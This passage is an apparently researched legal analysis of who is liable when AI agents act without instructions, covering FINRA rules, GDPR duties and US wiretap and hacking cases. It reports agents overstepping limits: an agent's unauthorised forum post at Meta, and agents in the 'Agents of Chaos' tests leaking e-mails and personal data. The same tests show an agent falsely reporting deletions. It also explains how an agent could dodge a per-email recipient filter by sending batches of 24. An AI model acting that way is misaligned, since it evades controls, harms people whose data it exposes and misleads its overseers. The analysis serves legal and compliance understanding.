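FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and leave a chain of steps that is difficult to trace. It suggests that firms consider where a person should have to approve an action, how to restrict what agents can do, and how to record what they did. These suggestions create no new duties, but the report makes it harder for a firm to claim that it didn't foresee an agent exceeding its authority.

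### A broker's agent promises 8%

Suppose a broker gives an AI agent his client list, the firm's research and an e-mail account, and tells it only to "keep clients informed". The agent reads about a new bond fund and writes to 300 private clients that the fund will earn them 8% this year, whatever the market does. The broker finds out when a client calls to buy.

The table sets out the main rules that apply. The first five concern the message, and the last concerns the firm's controls.

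| Rule | Problem | Does the missing instruction help? |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2210, approval | A qualified supervisor must approve a promotional message to more than 25 retail investors before it goes out. Nobody did. | No |
| FINRA Rule 2210, content | The rule bans promissory, exaggerated and misleading statements, and requires a balanced account of the risks. | No |
| FINRA Rule 2150 | A firm may not guarantee a customer against loss. "Whatever the market does" comes close to a guarantee. | Perhaps, if the firm can argue that it never gave one |
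| SEC Regulation Best Interest | If the message recommends the fund, the broker needs a reasonable basis for thinking that the purchase serves each client's interest. | No |
| SEC Rule 10b-5, fraud | The rule covers false statements about securities made knowingly or recklessly. | Yes, unless somebody disregarded an obvious danger |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | The firm needed a reasonable system for catching such a message. | No, if the firm had no such system |

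The fraud rule raises the same difficulty as the British offence of knowingly or recklessly misleading investors, because the broker did not know about the sentence. However, the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act cover negligent misstatements in the sale of securities. The SEC could rely on those parts and argue that giving an unsupervised agent 300 addresses was negligent.

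AI agents could expose a weakness in the approval rule. A message sent to 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30-day period is "correspondence", which a firm must supervise but need not approve in advance. An agent could easily write 300 personal letters that each discuss the client's own portfolio and then make the same promise in different words. The firm might argue that each letter is correspondence. It is not clear how similar the letters would have to be for FINRA to count them as one communication. The firm would gain little from the argument, since the ban on promissory statements also covers correspondence.

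### The supervision that should have existed

Rule 3110 requires a firm to supervise its "associated persons", such as brokers, and an AI agent is not one. The rule still covers the agent's conduct here because the agent was doing the work of a broker, who is an associated person, and because the firm must also supervise the types of business it conducts and its correspondence.

Under a reasonable system, the firm's procedures would have named someone to approve each agent, its instructions and its permissions before it had access to any client. The instruction "Keep clients informed" would probably have failed that review, because it doesn't specify whether the agent may discuss particular investments. The firm could have let the agent write drafts but send only routine items, such as statements and appointment reminders. Its mail system could have held anything addressed to more than 25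 clients until a supervisor approved it, and flagged phrases like "will earn". Somebody should also have read a sample of the individual messages and recorded the review.

Agents sometimes get around such limits, as some of Anthropic's models did. A mail agent that could not write to 300 people at once might send batches of 24. A filter would catch this if it counted recipients over 30 days, but not if it counted them per e-mail.

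If the firm had a sound system and one of the agent's messages still got through, the firm probably did not break Rule 3110, which requires a reasonably designed system, not perfect results. It would still have broken Rule 2210, because the clients received the promise. A firm that lets an agent write to clients with no controls may be in breach of Rule 3110 even before the agent writes anything false.

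FINRA could take action against the firm, the broker and possibly his supervisor. It could not discipline the agent's developer, because it has authority only over its member firms and the people associated with them. FINRA has told firms that they stay responsible for work they outsource to vendors. In *Mobley*, by contrast, the statute's definition of an employer lets applicants sue the vendor directly. The firm could try to recover its losses from the developer under their contract, but the contract may well limit the developer's liability to a small sum.

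### What would reduce the penalty

The lack of an instruction matters much more when FINRA chooses a sanction. Its Sanction Guidelines distinguish between intentional, reckless and negligent misconduct, so a broker who never saw the promise is in a better position than one who wrote it. Under the guidelines, FINRA also considers the harm to customers, the firm's disciplinary record, and whether the firm had reasonable procedures.

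The firm's actions on the first day could be equally important. It should stop the agent, keep the logs and tell all 300 clients that the promise was false. If 12 of them have already bought the fund, it should offer to reverse the purchases at its own expense. Under the Guidelines, a firm gets credit for correcting the problem and compensating customers before FINRA steps in, and for accepting responsibility. A firm that keeps blaming the software may therefore pay more than one that admits its controls were poor.

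Reporting the incident helps less if the firm had to report it anyway. FINRA requires firms to report some of their own violations within 30 days, including those with widespread impact on customers, and a false promise to 300 people might qualify. Under Regulatory Notice 19-23, FINRA gives extra credit only to firms that go beyond their obligations, for example by helping investigators understand what happened. A full record of the agent's instructions and actions would help them do that.

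Earlier warnings would count heavily against the firm. If the agent had promised one client 6% in March, and the broker had corrected that message but left the agent's settings alone, the agent's promise to 300 clients in June would make the broker look reckless. The SEC might then have a fraud case.

### Firms that blame their software

No firm is known to have defended itself in a FINRA, SEC, FTC or CMA enforcement action by saying that its AI agent acted without instructions. The cosmetic clinic in Hamm lost after arguing that its chatbot worked autonomously, but the claim was brought by a consumer association, not a regulator.

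Older cases about automated systems suggest how American financial regulators would respond to an AI agent that breaks a rule. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large trading firm, switched on new software after failing to update one of its servers. While processing 212 customer orders, the system sent more than four million orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Nobody at Knight wanted those trades, but the SEC did not have to show intent, because its market access rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to stop erroneous orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in 2013. Its software was ordinary code with a mistake in it, but the rule would also apply if an AI agent placed the orders, because it covers the broker's controls regardless of how the software works.

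FINRA's 2021 settlement with Robinhood, an online broker, is closer to the hiring cases because the software made decisions about people. Robinhood used "approval bots" to decide which customers could trade options, a risky type of investment. FINRA found that supervisors did little to oversee the bots, which approved customers who did not meet the firm's own criteria, including some who had given inconsistent information. For these and other failings, Robinhood had to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in compensation to customers. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

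## Assistants that disclose personal data, under European and UK law

Data protection law, like the rules for brokers, imposes duties directly on the organisation that uses the data. A firm in Europe or the UK that lets an AI agent read its mail is responsible for what the agent does with the personal data it finds there, and proving that nobody asked for a disclosure usually does little to help the firm. It is less clear how far the agent's developer shares that responsibility, or whether a private person running an agent at home has any duty.

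### Two weeks of tests

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to make AI agents fail (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, and used either Anthropic's Claude Opus or the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. They had e-mail accounts, their own files and access to the chat service Discord, where their owners and other people could write to them.

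One agent gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 e-mails, with senders and subjects, and then the full text of nine unrelated to him. Another agent managed a fictional man's mailbox, where the team had planted a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. It refused a request for the Social Security number, but disclosed all three when it passed on complete messages.

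In those cases an outsider had asked for the e-mails. In others, agents disclosed more than anyone had requested. An agent called Ash said it would reply to a confidential message by e-mail only, while posting the reply in a public channel. Another agent revealed its owner's private e-mail address while refusing to arrange a meeting with him. Ash also published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. Shapira and colleagues call that post autonomous, although Ash's owner had asked it for at least one other public post about its activities.

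The agents were also unreliable when they reported deleting information. After one of the six researchers complained, Ash removed the names from its memory files and said the record was gone, but the names were still in the conversation it was working from. Another time, it reported that it had deleted a secret, but its owner then found the e-mail still in the mailbox.

After the two weeks, the team also tested a false accusation. A researcher posing as Ash's owner told Ash to warn everyone about a named person who was supposedly planning violence, and Ash e-mailed its whole contact list. This is evidence that an agent may spread an accusation without checking it, but not that it will invent one, because the impostor supplied the story and the order.

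The researchers were looking for failures and did not estimate how often they occur. The agents also passed some tests, refusing to forge a sender's address or change a bank account number in stored mail. They rarely started anything on their own. An office that uses a similar agent therefore knows that such disclosures can happen, but not how often to expect them.

In March 2026, The Information and The Verge reported a less direct exposure of data at Meta. An engineer asked an internal AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on a company forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and so exposed company and user data to unauthorised staff for almost two hours. Meta said that no user data was mishandled.

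### Controller and processor

Suppose Tom, who works for an architecture firm in Dublin, emails his manager a doctor's note saying he needs two weeks off for depression. The manager tells the firm's AI agent to "send everyone what they need for Thursday's meeting". The agent sends the drawings to eleven colleagues and two people at the client. It attaches the doctor's note, because the note explains why Tom will be absent, and adds that he is on long-term leave.

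The firm is the controller, since it decides why it keeps staff data and chose to connect an agent to the mailbox. The manager acted for the firm and is not a separate controller. The agent cannot be a controller either. *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, rejects the idea that an agent has its own legal status, but recognises that some firms might try to blame their software when something goes wrong.

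The agent's supplier is normally a processor if the mail passes through its servers and it handles the mail only on the firm's behalf. The GDPR requires a contract that limits the supplier to the firm's documented instructions. A supplier that uses the mail for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), which Ireland's Data Protection Commission published on 4 December, reports that several technology companies had planned to train AI models on private messages that agents and similar tools extracted. They dropped the plan after the Commission told them it would break the GDPR.

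It is harder to say who chose the recipients of Tom's note. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, treats who gets access to data as a decision for the controller. No human at either company made that decision here. A court would probably attribute it to the firm, which gave the agent access to the mailbox and the power to send.

The firm could answer that the supplier had designed the agent to attach whatever seemed relevant, which would make the two companies joint controllers. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the EU Court of Justice held that an online shop was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting and transmitting visitors' data through a "Like" button on its website. But the shop and Facebook both benefited commercially from the transfer, whereas the agent's supplier gained nothing from sending Tom's note to a client.

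A developer that only sells software for the firm to run on its own computers never handles the data, so it is neither controller nor processor. The GDPR encourages such developers to design for privacy but imposes no direct duty on them. Tom would need another basis for suing the developer, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive does not count a data leak as damage.

### The duties the firm broke

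Tom sent the note so that his manager could approve his absence. Using it to brief a client breaches purpose limitation, which bars an organisation from reusing personal data in a way that is incompatible with its reason for collecting them. The note also contains health data, one of the "special categories" that an organisation may use only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent or a need under employment law. None of those grounds covers telling the client about Tom's depression.

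The firm probably breached its duty of security too. Article 32 requires measures appropriate to the risk, and the firm's agent could read everything in a manager's mailbox and write to outsiders without any check. The ICO says organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. The firm could have kept messages about sickness and pay in a folder the agent couldn't open, or held any attachment to an outside address until someone approved it.

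The covering message breached the duty of accuracy, because two weeks is not long-term leave. The ICO warns that false information in an agent's memory can affect many later decisions. If the agent has recorded Tom as absent and helps to allocate work next month, it may leave him off a project for a reason nobody at the firm would think to check.

The firm can break all of these duties without anyone intending to. A fine requires intention or negligence, but in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) the Court of Justice held that the regulator need not prove that management acted or even knew. The ruling that helps the firm most is *NVSC*, decided the same day, about a Lithuanian Covid app. The court held that a regulator can fine a controller for what its processor did on its behalf, but not where the processor acted in a way the controller could not reasonably be taken to have agreed to.

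The exception in *NVSC* concerns a processor that departs from the arrangement. The firm would argue that it never agreed to circulate a medical note, but the supplier's employees only kept the service running. A regulator would say that the firm had agreed to an arrangement in which the software chose attachments.

### The 72 hours

A controller must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Unauthorised disclosure counts as a breach even if it was accidental. Regulators have long treated a message to the wrong person as a breach, so an agent's misdirected e-mail would probably count even if the agent had permission to send e-mail and nobody broke through the controller's security.

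The firm would almost certainly have to report this breach, because thirteen people received a colleague's diagnosis. If the risk to Tom is high, the firm must also tell him without undue delay. If a supplier discovers a breach first, it must inform the firm, which remains responsible for reporting it.

The time limit for reporting a breach runs from when the firm becomes aware of it, which the EDPB interprets as having a reasonable degree of certainty that a breach has happened. Suppose one recipient replies on Monday, "Did you mean to send this?", and the agent answers the message itself. The manager reads the exchange a week later. On a literal view, the firm became aware only then, because the agent's handling of the reply doesn't mean that any person knew about it.

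That argument would not help the firm much. The EDPB expects controllers to have systems for detecting breaches promptly, so a firm that leaves every complaint to its agent may breach its security duty even if it reports within 72 hours of reading the complaints. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip to the Philadelphia police in its own logs, and a data controller with similar logs could also be criticised for detecting a breach so slowly.

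The firm's report must describe what it has done to limit the damage. The firm could ask the recipients to delete the note and confirm that they have. It should not rely on the agent's word that the note is gone, given what Ash told its owner about the secret. If the firm does not know all the facts within 72 hours, it may send them in stages.

### Disobedient staff: *GP v. juris* and *Morrisons*

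Suppose the firm had written "Never share medical information" in the agent's instructions, and the agent shared it anyway. Two rulings on employees who disobeyed their employers suggest different answers on whether the firm can rely on that prohibition.

In *GP v. juris* (2024), a German lawyer told juris, a company that runs a legal database, to stop using his data for direct marketing. Juris posted him more advertising in January 2019 and, after he complained, another leaflet in May. He sued for compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR. The company replied that it had a system for handling objections and that the leaflets went out because someone had failed to follow its instructions.

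Article 82 exempts a controller that proves it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The Court of Justice held that the company could not meet that test merely by pointing to a failure by a person acting under its authority, because controllers must make sure that their staff apply their instructions correctly. The court reasoned that if a staff member's disobedience were enough to excuse the controller, the right to compensation would lose much of its value. The controller must instead prove that there was no causal link between its own breach of duty and the damage.

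*Morrisons* (2020), decided by the UK Supreme Court, arose from a data leak by Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain who held a grudge over a disciplinary warning. His job required him to send the payroll data of the whole workforce to outside auditors. He kept a copy and later put the details of almost 100,000 employees online. More than 9,000 of them sued Morrisons.

The trial judge found that Morrisons had not caused the leak by breaching data protection rules, but held it vicariously liable for Skelton's wrongdoing. The Supreme Court reversed the finding of vicarious liability because Skelton's act was not closely enough connected with his work. His job had given him the opportunity to leak the data, but he was pursuing a personal vendetta, not his employer's business.

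*GP v. juris* fits an AI agent much better than *Morrisons*, which is about vicarious liability for a person's wrong and depended on that person's motive. The agent had no grudge against Tom and attached the note while doing the job the manager had given it. If a human assistant had made the same mistake for the same reason, the firm would probably have been vicariously liable even under *Morrisons*. Skelton also became a controller of the data he copied, and software cannot be a controller.

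The company in *GP v. juris*, by contrast, made nearly the same excuse the architects would make, that a correct instruction existed but someone under its authority did not follow it. Although the ruling concerns persons acting under a controller's authority, and an agent is not a person, that difference hardly helps the architects. If a controller cannot excuse itself by blaming an employee, who has a will of his own, it would be odd to let it blame a tool.

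Two limits on *GP v. juris* favour the firm. The EU court decided the case after Brexit, so it does not bind British courts, although they may take it into account and the UK version of Article 82 has the same wording on this point. The ruling also does not make controllers automatically liable. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), where a shop assistant had mistakenly handed one customer's papers to another, the same court held that such an error does not by itself prove that the controller's security measures were inadequate.

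The architects might therefore show that they had tested the agent, restricted its access and filtered its outgoing mail, and that the note still got through. This would be a decent answer to the claim about security, but it would not give them a legal ground for sending health data to a client, and sending it without one is a separate breach. No court has decided whether a controller with good safeguards can escape liability when its AI agent discloses data without being told to.

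### What Tom could recover

Tom has to prove a breach of the GDPR, damage, and a link between them. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a breach alone is not enough, but that national courts may not require the damage to reach a certain level of seriousness. Distress can count as damage. The customer in *MediaMarktSaturn* had a weak claim because the shop recovered his papers within about half an hour and nobody seemed to have read them, whereas Tom's colleagues did read his note.

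English courts take a similar approach. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a pension administrator had posted police officers' annual statements to old addresses. The Court of Appeal held that a claim need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, but that a fear of misuse must be well founded to count as damage. If the firm were in London, Tom would have an easier case than the officers, because he would not be relying on a fear of what strangers might do with an unopened envelope.

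Tom's compensation would probably be modest, because Article 82 damages are meant to compensate, not to punish. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that about €100 could be appropriate for loss of control alone over data taken from Facebook. Sending a diagnosis to colleagues and a client is much more serious, and Tom could claim more if he lost work because of it.

Tom might also sue the supplier. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors, or acted outside or contrary to the controller's lawful instructions. The supplier's contract allows it to process data only as the firm directs, and nobody directed it to send the note, which could count against it. The supplier would reply that the manager's request to send everyone what they needed was the instruction, and that its software carried it out, although badly.

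More specific prohibitions from the firm strengthen Tom's argument against the supplier. A firm that typed "Never share medical information" into the agent's settings can show the court that instruction. If both companies are liable, Tom can recover the full amount from either, and the one that pays can claim a share from the other.

### An agent at home

The GDPR does not apply to a private person's "purely personal or household activity", and UK law has the same exemption. If a woman has an agent organise family visits and it mentions her brother's diagnosis in an e-mail to their cousins, she is probably exempt. Her brother could not use Article 82 against her, though he might have a claim under national privacy law. The GDPR's preamble makes clear that the exemption does not cover the company that provides the agent.

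The household exemption does not cover work. If Tom's manager had connected his personal agent to the office mailbox, he could not claim that forwarding the note was a household matter. The owner of the furniture workshop is not exempt either, however small her business.

Publishing personal data online usually ends the household exemption. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a volunteer at a Swedish church used her home computer to make a web page about her colleagues, which mentioned that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. The Court of Justice held that the page was not a household activity, because it made the data accessible to an indefinite number of people. It also held that the reference to the foot injury was health data.

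Bodil Lindqvist chose to publish her page. Suppose the woman's agent keeps a diary of its work on a public blog without being told to, and the brother's diagnosis appears there. The reasoning in *Lindqvist* depends on who can see the data, not on what the person at home intended, which suggests that the woman has lost the exemption. She could compare herself to someone whose address book a hacker puts online, who surely does not become subject to the GDPR. But she set up the agent and gave it access to the blog, whereas the hacker is a stranger. No court has decided whether her position is closer to Lindqvist's or to that of the hacker's victim.

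The deployer of MJ Rathbun would have no such argument, because they told the agent to blog. If they live in the EU or the UK, data protection law probably applies to the post about Scott Shambaugh. They could try to rely on the exemptions for journalism and free expression. In *Buivids* (2019), the Court of Justice accepted that a man who was not a journalist might still be engaged in journalism when he posted a video of police officers on YouTube, if his only aim was to give the public information, opinions or ideas. A deployer who did not read the post would find it hard to prove that aim.

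### Holmen and the duty of accuracy

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT in 2024 who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill a third and was serving 21 years in prison. He has never been accused of any such crime. ChatGPT did correctly give his home town and the number and sex of his children.

In March 2025 the Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on his behalf. It argued that the answer was inaccurate personal data and that OpenAI had breached the GDPR simply by producing it. It did not sue for defamation. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output, adjust the model and pay a fine. No decision is known. Like *Walters*, the case concerns a chatbot, not an AI agent.

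An accuracy complaint avoids several obstacles that defeated Mark Walters. Holmen read the answer himself, so a defamation court might find that nobody had published it to anyone else, but the accuracy duty applies even if no third person sees the data. He also need not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew the story was false, or that it cost him money, unless he claims compensation.

The GDPR requires "every reasonable step" to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they are used for, rather than perfect accuracy. OpenAI could say that a chatbot's purpose is to generate likely text, that it warns users about errors, and that it has since given ChatGPT access to web search, which makes this mistake less likely. noyb answers that a small disclaimer cannot make false data lawful, and that the story may still be in the model even if ChatGPT no longer repeats it.

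That last point is difficult because a model does not store a sentence about Holmen as a separate record. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO has taken a position on whether models can contain personal data, and that it thinks developers will find it hard to comply with UK law under current training practices.

An AI agent's statements are usually easier to deal with, because the agent leaves copies. When the workshop owner's mail agent wrote that the driver had stolen the wood, the accusation stayed in her sent mail and perhaps in the agent's memory. The driver can demand that she correct it, and she normally has a month to respond. She is the controller of the message and can find it, whereas OpenAI would have to change a model. The demand would not recall the copy the supplier has already read.

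The duty to report a data breach within 72 hours covers only security failures that lead to personal data being lost, altered, disclosed or accessed, although lawyers sometimes use "data breach" for any infringement of the GDPR. The accusation therefore does not have to be reported merely because it is false. Disclosing the doctor's note does trigger the duty. The mistake about long-term leave would not have triggered it if the agent had made that mistake in a file that only the manager could open.

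### What regulators have said about agents

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has been the most direct regulator about agents that act without instructions. On 8 October 2026 Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that the autonomy of AI agents "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Stan reports that the ICO has asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests and deployments, after agents bypassed protections or reached outside systems.

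The ICO opened a call for evidence the same day. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, describes a 37-page document on six themes, including security, accountability, and fairness and purpose limitation. For each theme, the ICO states its current expectations and asks companies how they manage in practice. The document is not binding, but the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed its guidance on these subjects as forthcoming.

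The January report has even less formal weight, because the ICO states that reports in that series are neither guidance nor formal expectations. An organisation could still use it to learn where trouble is likely. The ICO focuses particularly on agents with no clear purpose, agents connected to databases they don't need, and agents that nobody can monitor or stop. The architects' agent had at least the second of these faults.

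Spain's regulator, the AEPD, went further in February 2026 with *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, a 71-page guide for controllers and processors. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains that the guide relates the main GDPR duties to features of agents such as memory, planning and autonomy. Iglesias's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* notes that the AEPD calls for specific analysis of the division of roles when an agent uses third-party services or is itself supplied by another company, and expects the controller to design and document the data flows. To do that, the architects would have had to write down that the agent could take attachments from a manager's mailbox and send them to clients, and somebody might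 have noticed the danger.

In October the AEPD also advised ordinary users to set clear limits, avoid permanent authorisations, and review an agent's memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). A home user may have no legal duty to follow this advice, but a business that ignored it would have trouble arguing that its security was appropriate.

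At EU level, the EDPB adopted an opinion in December 2024 on developing and using AI models, but it does not specifically address agents. The Irish statement of December 2026 is more recent and matters more than most national statements because Ireland is the lead regulator for many large technology companies. However, its conclusions are limited to AI training, so they do not cover who is responsible when an agent forwards a doctor's note.

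The Data Protection Commission identifies a problem for anyone who, like Tom, writes to a person with an AI agent. Tom sent the note to his manager and probably had no idea that software would read it too. Only the person who connects the agent gives it permission. People in Tom's position have also begun to object to that in American courts, under wiretap laws.

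## Meeting recorders and shopping agents: permission from one person but not another

A user can pass on to an AI agent only the rights the user has. The workshop owner can let an agent listen to her calls and log in to her shopping accounts, so the agent has actual authority from her. But she can't consent to a recording on behalf of the customer on the call, or change an online shop's conditions of access. In Europe, the customer could rely on the duties of a data controller. American claimants have mostly used laws against wiretapping and hacking from the 1960s and 1980s.

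Three cases in the federal court for the Northern District of California test those laws. *Brewer v. Otter.ai* and *Ambriz v. Google* concern software that listens to conversations and is at most a borderline AI agent. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns a shopping agent.

### California's all-party consent rule

Section 632 of California's Penal Code, part of the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, prohibits intentionally recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone taking part. In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the state's Supreme Court held that a conversation is confidential, even if its subject is not secret, when a participant reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. Section 631 covers outsiders who tap a line or read a message in transit, and anyone who helps them. Federal law is more lenient and usually allows a recording if one participant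 agrees, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort.

Under the California act, a victim can claim $5,000 per violation or three times their actual loss, whichever is greater, even if they lost nothing. Suppose the owner holds a video meeting with six people, and her notetaking software records them all without their consent. At one violation per person, the damages would be 6 × $5,000 = $30,000. Fifty weekly meetings with the same people would bring the total to $1.5 million. The Constitution may limit the total in very large class actions, as the Ninth Circuit held in *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a case about automated marketing calls.

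A host outside California may still be liable under Californian law. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), brokers in Georgia, where one person's consent is enough, had recorded calls with Californian clients. California's Supreme Court applied the Californian rule, though it refused damages for calls the brokers had already recorded.

### Otter.ai and the people who never signed up

Otter.ai sells an assistant that joins meetings on Zoom, Google Meet or Microsoft Teams and transcribes them. Justin Brewer, a Californian, sued the company on 15 August 2025 over a confidential conversation that he says it secretly recorded. According to LAist, he alleges that the assistant does not ask attendees for permission by default, and that nobody tells them Otter uses the recordings to improve its AI. The court later combined his suit with others as *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*.

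Otter argued that it acts only for the customer who holds the account or runs the meeting. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims go ahead. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them for its own purposes, including developing machine-learning models. They could therefore argue that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper.

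Lee dismissed the plaintiffs' computer-hacking claims and several narrower ones, but allowed them to try again, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Some plaintiffs also had not alleged enough facts to show they could reasonably expect privacy. No later ruling has been reported, and the plaintiffs have not yet proved that Otter recorded anyone unlawfully.

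### Ambriz and the vendor that could use the call

*Ambriz v. Google* goes further, because the court did not require an allegation that the vendor had actually used the conversations for itself. Google sells call centres a service that can answer callers with a "virtual agent", transcribe what they say and suggest replies to human staff. Its clients included Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot, according to MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*. Misael Ambriz, who had phoned Verizon, sued Google in October 2023.

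Google said it only supplied its business clients with a software tool. FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California's Privacy Laws* describes two tests that California judges have applied to that defence. Under the extension test, a vendor counts as an outsider only if it used the data for its own purposes; otherwise it is an extension of its client, like a tape recorder. Under the capability test, a vendor counts as an outsider if it could use the data that way.

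On 10 February 2025 Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the *Mobley* case, applied the capability test and refused to dismiss the claim. Pearl Cohen's *Google May Be Unlawfully Eavesdropping with AI According to Federal Court* reports that she relied on Google's terms of service, which let it train AI on customer data if the client approves. The client's agreement was not enough, because the callers had to consent too. No final judgment in the case is known.

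The capability test seems harsh on a vendor that keeps its promises. Almost any company that processes speech on its own servers could technically use it for something else, so a contract forbidding other uses would hardly help the vendor. But a caller can't see that contract or check whether the vendor obeys it. Otter's opponents may not need the test, since they allege that Otter actually did use the speech for something else. The choice of test would matter most for a vendor that writes a summary and immediately deletes the audio.

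Later judges have followed Lin, including one who ruled against the call-analysis company Invoca, according to Holland & Knight. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let a similar claim proceed against a company whose AI takes restaurant orders by phone. That product is closer to an AI agent because it talks to the caller and carries out a task.

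*The Collapse of Capability Theory*, a law journal article, argues that a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling, *Popa v. Microsoft*, threatens this whole line of cases. Microsoft's software had recorded a woman's clicks on a pet-supply website, and the appeal court held that she could not sue in federal court because she had suffered no concrete injury. The ruling has not had that effect in the case against Otter, where Lee accepted that recording a private conversation could be such an injury. The concrete-injury requirement applies only in federal courts, so claimants who cannot meet it may still be able to sue in a California state court.

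### Vendor, host or both

Brewer sued only Otter, and Ambriz sued only Google, but a host who switches on a recorder is also exposed to liability. Otter's best defence, that it is just the host's tool, makes the host's position worse, because it means the host made the recording, and section 632 applies to participants as well as outsiders. If Otter is wrong, the host may have helped an outsider to listen, which section 631 also prohibits.

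Claimants can sue both the platform and the customer that uses it. A suit in Illinois named the call platform RingCentral and its customer Heartland Dental, but a judge dismissed it in January 2026. The suit relied only on the federal act, so its dismissal is a poor guide to what a host would owe in California.

Consent is the host's most practical protection. People can consent by their conduct, as the claimant in *Rojas v. HSBC* (2023) did, according to Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools*. A clear announcement followed by a chance to leave may therefore be enough. A small icon is less reliable. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* notes that the form and timing of the notice vary between products, and that some let only the host or subscriber manage the settings. Granola, a notetaker that captures sound directly from the user's computer, doesn't appear in the meeting, so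 its users would find it particularly hard to show that other participants had agreed by staying. A proposed class action against Granola's maker began in July 2026.

The lack of an instruction could matter because section 632 covers only intentional recording. In *People v. Superior Court* (1969), California's Supreme Court held that a person must either aim to record a confidential conversation or know that this is substantially certain to happen. If the workshop owner has linked a notetaker to her calendar so that it joins every call, she knows it will record confidential meetings, and not having pressed a button for this one hardly helps her. She would have a better defence if she had asked a general-purpose agent to "help with Thursday's meeting" and it had started recording, though she had never set it up to do so. No court is known to have decided such a case.

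These laws are harder to apply to an agent that reads mail. Section 631 applies to reading a message in transit, but the agent that found Tom's doctor's note presumably opened it after it had reached his manager's mailbox.

### Perplexity's shopping agent and the first injunction

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI agent, the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. It can also buy things through the user's password-protected Amazon account.

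Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. After technical blocks and a warning letter failed, Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. The federal act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation.

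On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold eight days later.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) supported Chesney's view. The Ninth Circuit held that a platform can withdraw a company's access even when the platform's users have consented to that access. The court compared the platform to a bank, which can turn away someone carrying a shotgun even if a friend has lent that person the key to a safe-deposit box.

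### Who entered Amazon's computers

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction, holding that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. It did not decide whether Amazon's ban overrode its customers' permission. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning that only the user's browser exchanged data directly with Amazon's servers, while Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back instructions. The court therefore treated the user as the one who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

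The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the statute punishes "whoever" gains access, and that word means a person. The court wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also noted that the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for civil claims, so courts should read its ambiguities in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's theory, customers might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity gain access.

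The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because the judges in that case had focused on authorisation and assumed that the company itself had gained access. The rule from the bank example still stands, but a developer can avoid it if only the customer gains access.

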